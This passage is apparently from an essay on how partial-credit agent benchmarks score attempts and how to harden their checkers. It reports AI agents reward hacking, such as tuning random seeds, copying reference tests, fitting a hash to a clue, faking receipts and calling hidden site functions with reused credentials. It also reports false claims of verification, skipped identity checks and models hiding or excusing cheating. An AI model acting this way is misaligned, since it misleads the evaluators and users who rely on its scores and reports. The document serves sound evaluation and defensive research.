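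The two model judges resisted these attacks much better. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a separate role as judge, gave a partial score based on the final state, the changes and the transcript. Its average came entirely from one pair, where it gave the adversary an extra 0.333. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its own checklist from each task's instruction before it saw any attempts. Its only result above the threshold was 0.105, on the same task.

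However, those attempts were designed to fool historical scoring. When the attacker targeted each judge directly, mean inflation rose to 0.069 for DeepSeek, with 4 of 14 pairs above the threshold, and to 0.048 for Gemini, with 3 of 15. Both means are still well below the mean for historical scoring.

Pass/fail scoring would also remove the inflation, since none of these attempts finished the task. But it gave every honest attempt a zero, so its average error in measuring their progress was 0.540, compared with 0.036 for the DeepSeek judge and 0.041 for the Gemini judge.

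The experiment has only 24 tasks, including six for development, and its environment has no networks, random failures or open-ended browsing. A real benchmark's checkers will rarely match the user's needs as exactly as the final-state rule matched the certifier, so final-state scoring won't have zero inflation in practice. The attacker was instructed to maximise the score, so the results show how much historical scoring can inflate scores under attack, but they don't measure how often an agent would exploit it without being asked.

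### An earlier solution from reinforcement learning

This problem is an old one in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a navigation agent that gets a reward at each landmark. The agent may learn to circle one landmark forever instead of reaching its destination.

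Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy, *potential-based reward shaping*, in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number for how close it is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then pays an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, and each payment is simply the change in potential. Adding up the payments over an attempt with T steps gives

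[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. An agent that circles a landmark and returns to where it started earns nothing, because Φ is the same at both ends of the loop.

Φ is the share of conditions that hold in the expense claim. The agent that finishes and then undoes half its work gains 0.25 four times and loses 0.25 twice, so it scores 0.5, the same as the agent that stops halfway. If an attempt starts at zero, its final-state score is the sum of these changes in Φ. Historical scoring counts the gains but doesn't deduct the losses.

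Historical scoring avoids the endless loop if it credits each condition only once, but this is a weaker protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus prevents repeated credit but can still change which trajectories an agent prefers. For example, the bonus can make it worthwhile to satisfy one condition briefly and then break it to satisfy another.

Potential-based shaping was meant to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives a version of this guarantee for attempts of limited length. It sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, so the total reward is the task reward minus the starting potential. The agent can't influence the starting potential, so the best behaviour stays the same.

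But setting the final potential to zero also cancels all the progress rewards, so an unfinished attempt would get no credit for its progress. That would defeat the purpose of a partial-credit benchmark, so such a benchmark has to keep the final potential. It still gives no credit for loops, but it loses the guarantee, and an agent may do better by meeting easy conditions than by trying to finish.

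*Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, deliberately accepts this trade. It rewards changes in a potential that equals 1 exactly when the task's own test passes, and it scores every passing attempt above every failing one. Unfinished attempts can still receive different scores.

### Progress that someone else made

A final-state checker gives the agent credit for a condition no matter who made it true. The claims website might fill in the trip dates automatically, or a colleague might upload the receipts while the agent is working. Work can also carry over from a previous run. Gan and colleagues reset the websites before their evaluations but still found at least one task where this may have happened.

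For each condition that holds at the end, PartHackBench's certifier goes back through the log to the latest successful operation that changed the relevant records and credits whoever performed it. Yang and colleagues present this rule as a reproducible convention, not a general account of causation.

The convention can give odd results. If the agent attaches the receipts and a colleague accidentally deletes and restores them, the colleague gets the credit. An agent could also get credit for a colleague's work by deleting and restoring it. And if the agent notices that a receipt is missing and asks the colleague to upload it, the agent gets no credit, even though it did what the employee would want.

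Whether the agent has to do the work itself depends on the task. An employee who just wants a correct expense claim won't mind if a colleague supplied a receipt, but this matters to a researcher measuring the agent's own ability, especially if the colleague would have uploaded the receipt anyway. Running the task without an agent, or with one that does nothing, shows which conditions the environment satisfies by itself.

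PartHackBench provides little evidence on how much attribution matters. Restricting historical scoring to the agent's own work left its mean inflation on the shared pairs unchanged at 0.252, and the improvement in the experiment came from scoring the final state. But only four of the held-out tasks tested attribution specifically, and one of those produced no matched pair, so the test was too small to show that attribution is unimportant elsewhere.

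### What the final state leaves out

Some required steps leave no trace in the finished work. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense task, an agent is supposed to ask the user how to resolve an inconsistency in the records, but an agent that guesses correctly can submit exactly the same claim. The claim alone doesn't show whether the agent asked or guessed, and the guess could easily have been wrong. Six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve asking the user in this way.

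τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers, is a common example of final-state scoring. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a task counts as solved if the final records are equivalent to those produced by a reference sequence of operations. The agent can reach that state by any route, and the score doesn't measure how efficiently it worked or how it treated the customer.

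Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge the full transcript of each successful attempt. An attempt still counted as a success only if it passed six further checks on matters such as whether the agent followed company policy, described that policy correctly and reported prices accurately. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of customer service.

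| Model, shop tasks | Original success rate | Success rate with the six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |

Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking on the original measure but fell behind it once the checks applied. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. That supports the violations the judge reported but doesn't show how many the judge missed. They acknowledge that their rule treats every violation as equally serious.

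The seriousness of the violations matters a great deal. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examined transcripts from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Of 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned full reward, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. But across all of that model's attempts, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which few customers would notice. Far more seriously, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing an account. The models in both studies are a generation or more old, so their rates may not apply to current agents.

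An agent can also do harm and then remove the evidence. In one OSWorld 2.0 attempt, an agent uploaded a software project to a shared site with a secret access key included. If the agent had deleted the file containing the key a minute later, a check of the project's current files would have found nothing wrong, even though anyone could already have copied the key.

These cases call for a record of the attempt, but they don't justify historical credit for everything. A designer can decide for each condition when it has to hold:

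| Condition | When it has to hold |
|---|---|
| The amounts are correct | At the end |
| The agent asked the user about the inconsistency | At some moment before submission |
| The employee's bank details stay out of the team chat | Throughout the attempt |

Asking the user the question deserves historical credit because nothing the agent does later can undo it, but the amounts don't, because a later mistake makes them useless. A privacy condition works best as a gate on the whole history, so that an agent can't recover the points by deleting the message.

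The final state of the environment can often include the history. If the environment keeps a message log that the agent can't edit, a checker that runs once, at the end, can use the timestamps to confirm that the agent asked the user a question before submitting. The checker also needs to confirm that the question was relevant, since otherwise "Shall I continue?" would pass.

### OSWorld-Pro's rule for subgoals

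OSWorld-Pro bases most of its score on the agent's trajectory. Its 305 tasks have 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. A language model drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them and kept only tasks in which later subgoals depend on earlier ones. A model judge reads the whole trajectory and records for each step which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

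Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and colleagues, who built the benchmark, count a subgoal as completed if at least one step has the completion label. The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

The step labels are useful for diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

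A rule that credits a subgoal if "at least one step" completed it has the weakness that PartHackBench demonstrates. OSWorld-Pro's annotator instructions include an example task with four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. Suppose an agent adds the slide and the title, deletes the slide and then saves the file. Each subgoal has a step that completed it, so the task counts as complete, but the saved presentation doesn't contain the slide.

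Dependence between subgoals prevents some of these errors. If the agent deletes the slide before giving it a title, it can't complete the next subgoal. But an agent can still undo work once no remaining subgoal needs it. For example, it could save a perfect presentation and then delete the file without failing a subgoal, because none would remain.

Under the annotators' instructions, if an agent restarts or switches to a different method, only completions in the final attempt count. This rule doesn't clearly cover an agent that deletes a single slide and continues working. The model judge's prompt doesn't include the rule.

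The prompt also makes it hard for the judge to record a reversal. The judge may assign each step only to the previous step's subgoal or to the next subgoal. Once the agent has moved on to saving the file, the judge can't link a later deletion to the subgoal about the slide. The same rule can cause false negatives. If an agent saves the file with the wrong title, then goes back to correct it, the rule doesn't allow the judge to credit the correction.

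The judge may still be stricter than the rule requires. It receives all the steps together, so it could detect the deletion and withhold the completion label. PartHackBench's judges detected most rollbacks. The OSWorld-Pro judge's 94.1% agreement with human annotators on completed subgoals doesn't show whether it is stricter, because the annotators also label the step where a subgoal is first completed.

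A rollback test would show whether OSWorld-Pro still counts a task as complete after some of its progress is undone. An experimenter could take recorded attempts that completed every subgoal, add a few steps to each that undo one subgoal, and have the judge label the longer trajectory. If the task still counts as complete, OSWorld-Pro also needs to check that each subgoal's result still exists at the end. The step labels could still be used for diagnosis.

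## Reward hacking, weak checks and legitimate shortcuts

A condition can hold at the end of an attempt, and the agent can be the one that made it true, while the points still reflect very different things. Four invented attempts at the walking-route task from Yuan and colleagues, whose checker tests only the waypoints, would all get full credit:

| What the agent does | Route the user gets | What the credit reflects |
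|---|---|---|
| Reads the checker, sees that it ignores the mode of travel and leaves the map on driving | Driving | Reward hacking |
| Means to plan a walk but doesn't notice that the map is on driving | Driving | An honest mistake and a weak check |
| Changes settings at random until a walking route appears, and never confirms it | Walking | A lucky success |
| Types a web address that opens the walking route directly, without using the menus | Walking | A legitimate shortcut |

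Both driving routes are false positives. A checker that also tested the mode of travel would reject them and correctly accept both walking routes, without any evidence of the agent's intent. Only the trajectory can distinguish the hack from the mistake, or the lucky success from the competent one. If a designer responded to reward hacking by requiring one exact route, the checker would also reject the legitimate shortcut. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this tension between rigid checks, which can reject acceptable alternatives, and outcome-only checks, which can reward a result that only looks right.

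Lucky successes are common enough to affect comparisons. *AgentLens* (2026) examined agents that repair software and counted a pass as lucky if the agent reached it through a weak process. On 47 tasks, 10.7% of passing attempts were lucky, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Brute-force attempts and incomplete implementations accounted for 68.0% of the lucky passes. An incomplete implementation that passes the tests may also be a false positive, so lucky passes and false positives overlap. If the result is correct, the user has what they asked for, but the agent may not succeed again. Repeating the task measures its reliability more directly than deducting points for untidy work.

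An agent can also raise its score by searching for favourable random numbers. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that beats other programs in simulated battles. The agent read the simulator's code and found that the random numbers depended on the contents of the competing programs. It then tried different values for a number that had no effect on how its program played, and kept the value with the best results. In the results quoted in the paper, wins against one opponent varied from 23 to 40 out of 100. The paper classes this as reward hacking because the agentselected favourable random numbers instead of writing a better program.

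### The three-part test

Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, study attempts that a benchmark has marked as fully passed. They treat a pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it, and as *unearned* if the solution doesn't reflect the capability that the task is supposed to test. An unearned pass becomes a *violation*, their term for confirmed reward hacking, only if the trajectory gives direct evidence of three things:

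- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or deliberately misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do this, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the mechanism affected the scoring or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

One agent had to write tests for an existing software project. It downloaded the project's published version of the same test file, asked for the "verbatim" source, and submitted tests with the same structure and expected values. The download is the mechanism, the request for verbatim text shows intent, and the copied details link the download to the grade. In the invented expense claim, an agent that creates blank receipts to satisfy the three-file rule also meets all three conditions, but an agent whose download failed does not.

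Under the relevance condition, an agent can behave in a way that most people would call dishonest without committing a violation. One agent looking for an item on a published list retrieved only the article's opening words, but claimed that "the article states it directly" and that it had verified everything. Luo and colleagues labelled the pass unearned but not a violation, because there was no evidence that the false claims had produced it.

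Their treatment of failed attempts is less clear. Intent to affect the grade is enough under the main definition, but a more detailed rule requires an actual effect for several categories, including copied solutions and hard-coded answers. If an agent tries to exploit the scoring and fails, but passes anyway, its pass therefore counts as unearned but the attempt doesn't count as a violation. Even "unearned" seems wrong if the agent went on to solve the task properly, though the attempt is still a good reason to distrust it.

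### How other definitions differ

Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, prefer the word "cheating". They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They divide cheating into *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a flaw in the automated scoring. According to NIST, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent damages the measurement whether or not the model understood that intent, and even if no explicit rule forbade the solution.

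Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, distinguishes reward hacking by models from cheating by the people who submit results. A model is reward hacking if it exploits a loophole to complete a task without showing the capability that the task should measure, and the attempt then scores zero. If submitters cheat by altering the benchmark or giving the agent information about specific tasks, the Terminal-Bench team removes the submission. One company, for example, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, hosts 1,000 attempts for testing model judges. Their labels similarly separate cheating by the software around the model from reward hacking within the task.

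The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead defines cheating by the limits of the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), an action counts as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly forbidden and the agent takes it to reach its goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. AISI's use of the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

| Source | What the definition depends on | Does the model's intent matter? |
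|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade | Yes, unless the act is deceptive in itself |
| NIST | The gap between the evaluator's aim and the task as built | No |
| Terminal-Bench | A loophole used in place of the intended capability | Not mentioned |
| AISI | The scope and rules of the task | Intent to deceive isn't required |

The definitions can classify the same attempt differently. On one security benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability, but some got credit for crashing the server with a generic attack. Hamin and Edelman count this as grader gaming and attribute at least 4.8% of logged attempts to it. Terminal-Bench's wording would cover it too, because the agents didn't show the intended skill. Under AISI's definition, the answer depends on whether the scope or rules excluded such attacks, and under the three-part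 test, on whether the trajectory shows that the agent knew a crash wasn't a real solution.

The honest mistake with the driving route is harder to classify. NIST disregards the model's intent, which suggests that the mistake invalidates the measurement as much as a deliberate hack does. But NIST and Terminal-Bench both use the word "exploit", which is an odd word for what an agent does when it never noticed the gap in the check. Calling the credit unearned and reserving "reward hacking" for deliberate exploitation avoids this problem.

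### An invented constant and a misplaced file

In a Terminal-Bench task, an agent viewed an image and then computed a hash, a string of characters that changes completely if the input changes at all. The user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent included a constant in the calculation, and the hash began with those six characters. Luo and colleagues described the constant as invented and found no justification for it. They labelled the pass a violation and concluded that the agent had fitted its output to the clue instead of doing the intended computation.

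This label is convincing if the checker compares only the six disclosed characters. Hashes are usually written in hexadecimal, where each character has 16 possible values, so an arbitrary constant produces the right six with a probability of about 1 in 16.8 million (16⁶). An agent could find such a constant by trying millions of them, without understanding the image.

If the checker compares the whole hash, however, a pass would suggest that the agent had the correct constant. A constant found by searching for six matching characters would almost certainly produce a hash with the wrong characters after those six. The agent may have guessed an unclear part of the image and used the clue to confirm the guess, which would be sensible because the user supplied the clue. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much of the hash the checker compares before deciding what the agent did.

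Another agent wrote all seven tests a user had requested, and all seven ran successfully. It put them in a new file, but the grading rubric required an existing one. Luo and colleagues call this pass unearned but don't count it as reward hacking, since nothing suggests the agent gained from using a new file.

When an agent puts working tests in a new file instead of the existing one, whether its credit is unearned depends on what it was told. If the instruction named the existing file, the agent missed one requirement and satisfied the others. If only the rubric named that file, the new file is a valid alternative and the designers should correct the rubric. Partial credit makes this case easier to score fairly because designers can give separate points for working tests and for their location. The agent then loses only the points for location, and only if the user asked for a particular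 file.

An agent's use of other people's work can also be hard to classify. Adams, Patankar and Martin, who evaluate models at the AI company Poolside, describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* several ways coding agents found reference solutions, including searching a project's stored history. They are less sure how to classify the behavior of an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program. It looked for similar problems and found a small published renderer that had inspired the task but wasn't identical to what it required. They argue that relating a problem to solved ones is a central engineering skill. The agent's credit is legitimate if the task measures the ability to produce a working renderer, but doubtful if it measures the ability to devise one without help.

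### Bypassing the visible interface

On a desktop benchmark, agents often have a choice between the buttons on the screen and the files, code and data behind them. Yuan and colleagues examined the trajectories of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on all 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and counted the tasks on which each model did the following:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Read hidden application state** | **16** | **14** |
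| Read hidden browser state | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| **Bypassed the visible interface** | **27** | **45** |
| Changed the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Modified internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used hidden functions of an application | 6 | 3 |
| Reused login credentials for actions | 7 | 5 |

The rows under each total can add up to more than the total because one attempt may involve several behaviours. Across both models, agents read hidden state in about 14% of attempts and bypassed the interface in about 33%.

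Yuan and colleagues report these counts as safety findings, and they don't measure reward hacking or how many points the agents gained. In one task, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close, which could have destroyed a user's unsaved work, but closing the program doesn't satisfy a checkpoint by itself. Opus 4.7's higher total comes mainly from changes to the system environment.

The last three rows are closer to scoring shortcuts, because the agent operates the application from behind its interface. The order of the models reverses here, with GPT-5.5 using one of these three bypasses in 10 to 19 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 5 to 9. The lower limit for GPT-5.5 is 10 because the first two kinds of bypass can account for at most 17 of its 27 tasks.

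In one of these tasks, the user wanted the agent to select a suite at a Paris hotel and stop before entering personal details. A promotional pop-up kept moving across the page, and some buttons didn't respond. GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the site's internal functions and called them with the browser's login credentials. It then wrote its own checkout URL containing the hotel, room, dates and price. The resulting page showed the right suite, and the attempt scored 1.0.

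One argument for giving full credit is that a benchmark should predict how useful an agent is, so the agent's route shouldn't affect its score if the user gets the same result. OSWorld 2.0's final-state scoring fits this view, and its reward-hacking audits check for credit that an agent could earn "without satisfying the user's request". Yuan and colleagues also praise an agent that abandoned a video editor's menus and wrote a script to cover the spiders in a game recording.

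Shortcuts often don't give the user the same result as the intended method. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. In a presentation task, it produced rendered frames instead of the required editable objects. These are defects in the outcome, so better checkers can detect them without a rule about which methods are allowed. The hotel shortcut worked in the test, but the internal functions it used had the benchmark task's number in their names, so a real booking site wouldn't have them. Its success is therefore poor evidence that the agent could book a room elsewhere.

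The case against full credit is that OSWorld 2.0 is meant to test operation of the graphical interface, which Yuan and colleagues call "the central object of evaluation." They contrast the benchmark with Agents' Last Exam, which treats the interface as one tool among several. On this view, the hotel attempt bypassed the difficulty that the moving pop-up was supposed to create. GPT-5.5 did something similar in Chrome's dinosaur game, where it reached a passing score with a script that read the pixels and generated the key presses. The outcome argument has little force there, because nobody needs a high score in that game for its own sake.

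Both are among the six tasks that test whether an agent can cope with a constantly changing screen. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six and had a partial score of 57.8% on them, compared with 36.1% for Opus 4.7. Two of GPT-5.5's three completions apparently came from these scripts, so its lead is weak evidence that it handles moving interfaces better.

But a strict rule against bypassing the interface would go too far. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or internal functions on 77 of the 108 tasks, and mainly through the visible interface on only five. Yuan and colleagues count some of this work as valid. In a separate analysis of what blocked each agent, they accept workarounds consistent with the task but label a difficulty "untested" if the agent took a shortcut past it. They use this label for GPT-5.5 on the dinosaur game. The agent keeps its points for the task, but the attempt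 doesn't count as evidence that it can react to a moving screen.

Another reply is that the instructions must state any restriction on method. If they don't, a benchmark penalises agents for breaking a rule that nobody gave them, or rewards them for ignoring a rule that more careful agents inferred. NIST makes the second point, that loopholes put models that follow the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt and standard expectations about what agents may use. Adams and colleagues added to their prompts an explicit ban on copying solutions, which reduced reward hacking in early tests but didn't eliminate it. They argue that the ban was still worthwhile, because an unclear prompt can't explain why an agent broke a stated rule, and the evaluator can fairly penalise it.

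No instruction can list every forbidden act, and an employee shouldn't have to tell an agent not to fake receipts. It is more reasonable to require an explicit rule when a restriction serves only the measurement. Few employees would mind if an agent used a script to fill in a correct claim, so a designer who wants the agent to use the form has to say so or remove the other options from the environment. Yuan and colleagues argue that the hotel site's controls already set a boundary, and that a safer agent would have asked for help when the controls failed. This is a good reason to record a safety failure, but whether the agent should also lose points depends on whether its instructions required it to use those controls.

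### Whether intent matters for measurement

NIST considers a model's intent irrelevant to measurement. People use a score to judge what an agent can do, and unearned points make the agent look better than its work justifies. The size of this error doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to get the points.

The last premise is true of a single score, since blank receipts add the same 20 points to the expense claim either way. The premise about unearned points also holds if the work is really missing, but it doesn't apply to an agent that tried to tamper with a checker, failed and then did the task properly.

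The premise about what people use scores for is less secure, because "what an agent can do" is different from what it did. An agent that tries to plan a walking route and fails gives some evidence that it can't do the task, but one that exploits the checker may never have tried. A zero for the second agent correctly records that it didn't do the work, but is weak evidence of whether it could have.

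This problem affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally counts attempts that break the rules or use loopholes as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, as The Decoder reports, and METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capabilities. An agent's intent is therefore of limited use in measuring capability. If an agent took a shortcut instead of trying the task, an evaluator learns more by closing the loophole and running the task again than by choosing between zero and full credit.

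Intent matters much more for judging the model. An agent that knowingly fakes receipts may do so in a real office, whereas a failed download calls for a different remedy. Reliable evidence of intent is hard to find. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning. When asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

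A test that requires direct evidence of intent will therefore miss some deliberate exploitation, and it may miss more in models that write down less of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rarely produced any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Human reviewers can also disagree. Two researchers from Luo et al. independently labeled 39 passes as legitimate, unearned or reward hacking. They agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher on the other eight.

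Partial-credit benchmarks also have to decide how much of the score to remove when an agent cheats. Terminal-Bench gives the whole attempt a zero, which suits pass/fail tasks. In the expense claim, an agent that fakes the receipts but completes everything else correctly has still earned 80 points. If the benchmark removes only the 20 unearned points, the score still measures work, but a zero would make it partly a penalty for misconduct. A designer who wants that penalty can make honest evidence a condition for any credit. Another option is to keep the 80 points and report the fake receipts separately, as OSWorld 2.0 does with its safety checks.

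## Testing checks against cheap and wrong solutions before release

Designers have fewer cheating agents to deal with if they find weak checks before release. They can do this by submitting work that should earn few or no points and seeing how many it gets. These tests range from ones that need no agent to ones that need thousands of attempts by capable coding agents.

### Doing nothing

In a do-nothing run, the evaluation software sets up the task, waits, and runs the checkers on the untouched state. Every checkpoint that carries points should fail. This exposes conditions that were already true at the start, including those that hold only because there is nothing to check yet. If emails arrive or colleagues upload files during the task, the run must last long enough for that to happen.

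Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. Some of these tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the records unchanged, so an agent that never reads the request gets credit for refusing it.

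On a task where the ticket can't be changed, a do-nothing run scores above zero if the checker examines only the airline's records. To prevent this, the designer has to add a condition that inaction doesn't satisfy, such as telling the customer that the ticket can't be changed. A designer who keeps the old check can at least publish the do-nothing score beside the agents' scores.

In *EvoCowork*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a partial-credit benchmark of 240 office tasks. They scored reference, empty and corrupt outputs for every task, but seven tasks still gave unchanged input files 0.10 or 0.25 of the score. This has little effect on the benchmark's average. Even if all seven gave 0.25, an agent that did nothing would score 7 × 0.25 / 240, or about 0.7 points out of 100, compared with 42.25 for the best agent. On an affected task, however, an agent could get up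 to a quarter of the points by returning its input files unchanged.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, accepts a task only if a human-written reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. These two runs rule out checkers that accept everything or reject everything, but they are too coarse for partial credit. The seven faulty EvoCowork tasks would have met the do-nothing requirement, because unchanged files earned only part of the score.

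### Performing one trivial act

A do-nothing run misses any checkpoint that needs a click. The next test is a set of short scripts, each of which performs one trivial act. For the invented expense claim, the designer might write these four:

| Trivial act | Weakness it would expose |
|---|---|
| Create a draft and leave every default setting | The correct account code is the default |
| Submit an empty claim | The checker looks only at the claim's status |
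| Attach every file in the mailbox | The checker looks for the right receipts but ignores wrong ones |
| Attach blank files with plausible names | The checker counts files or reads only their names |

None of these acts should earn points under the rewritten checkpoints. If the first one does, the checker may still be working correctly, and the designer can fix the problem by choosing a trip that needs a different code. Many of the scripts can be reused. For example, a script that submits an empty file with the right name can test any task that asks for a document.

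Zhu and colleagues include several such steps in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. For checkers that compare states, the checklist requires a correct state complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it. Checkers that search an answer for the right text must prevent an agent from succeeding by guessing or by listing every possible answer. Other items cover task setup and how developers report results.

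Researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems it revealed. Seven benchmarks had flaws in their checks, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without resolving a single task. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, removed 33 percentage points of overestimated performance.

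Such scripts cover only the actions a designer thinks of. They also contain no real work, so they can't show whether a checker distinguishes a correct claim from an almost correct one.

### Breaking one requirement at a time

The designer tests that distinction with near-miss states, writing down which checkpoints should fail for each one before running the checkers. The table lists these expected failures for the rewritten expense claim, whose last checkpoint requires a submitted claim that meets the other four conditions.

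| Broken requirement | Dates and purpose | Receipts | Amounts | Account code | Submitted and correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100 |
| End date is a day late | **fail** | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | 80 |
| Hotel receipt is from another trip | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** | 60 |
| Taxi fare has two digits swapped | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | **fail** | 50 |
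| Account code is for training | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | 80 |
| Claim is still a draft | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | 90 |

Each row should fail exactly the checkpoints that depend on the broken requirement. If a checker passes where the designer expected a failure, that is a false positive. For example, a checker that only counts attached files will accept a hotel receipt from another trip.

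An unexpected failure usually means checkpoints overlap. Suppose the amounts checker calculates the expected total from whatever receipts are attached. The wrong hotel receipt then makes the amounts fail as well, and the score falls to 20 instead of 60. The designer may decide this is fair, but should know about it before publishing the weights. Tang and colleagues found such overlaps when they damaged outputs in MarrBench.

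A designer who looks only at whether the whole task passes would miss some of these errors. If the final checkpoint has its own, stricter test for receipts, the claim with the wrong hotel receipt correctly fails the whole task. But the weak receipts checker still awards 30 unearned points, which show up only in the results for individual checkpoints.

### The debt to mutation testing

Software engineers have judged their tests in this way for decades. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described the method, now called *mutation testing*, in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Each changed copy is a *mutant*. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have detected it. If every test passes, they would probably also miss a real mistake of the same kind. The usual measure is

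mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An *equivalent mutant* behaves exactly like the original program, so no test should fail on it.

Near-miss testing works like mutation testing, except that it changes the final state instead of the program and uses checkers instead of tests. Partial credit needs a stricter standard than the mutation score, because each near miss must fail the right checkpoints and pass the others. Some changes, like equivalent mutants, don't make the result wrong. For example, changing the account code from "6210" to "6210 Travel" doesn't break the claim. A designer who mistakes this for a near miss will change the checker so that it rejects correct work, which is why checkers also need to be tested on correct variants.

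Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which detect simple errors will also detect most complicated ones. This assumption can fail when errors cancel out. A checker that compares only the total of an expense claim will detect a hotel bill that is €20 too high, but not if the taxi fare is also €20 too low. Designers can add a few states with two broken requirements where they suspect errors could cancel, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

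Test data must also distinguish correct work from incorrect work. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, compares each submitted program with a correct one on generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a function returns zero for every negative number, a program that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only random negative numbers. They found that gaps in KernelBench's inputs caused it to overstate agents' ability to write correct programs by 31 percentage points.

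Sometimes a solution that breaks a requirement leaves the same observable final state as one that meets it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. In the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same observable state, so no final-state checker can distinguish the two. The designer has to change the environment, record more of the attempt or drop the requirement.

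Near-miss tests take little compute to run because they don't involve an agent, but somebody has to build the states. With one state per checkpoint, OSWorld 2.0 would need about 2,943 (108 × 27.25). Its websites store their contents as structured text that a task designer can edit, so changing a date or an amount takes little time, but damaging an edited video in exactly one way is harder.

Yuan and colleagues test the prompts for OSWorld 2.0's model judges on both correct states and near misses ("confusable incorrect states"). They also describe unit tests and adversarial tests for the ordinary checkers, but don't say whether these include a near miss for every checkpoint.

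### Telling agents to cheat

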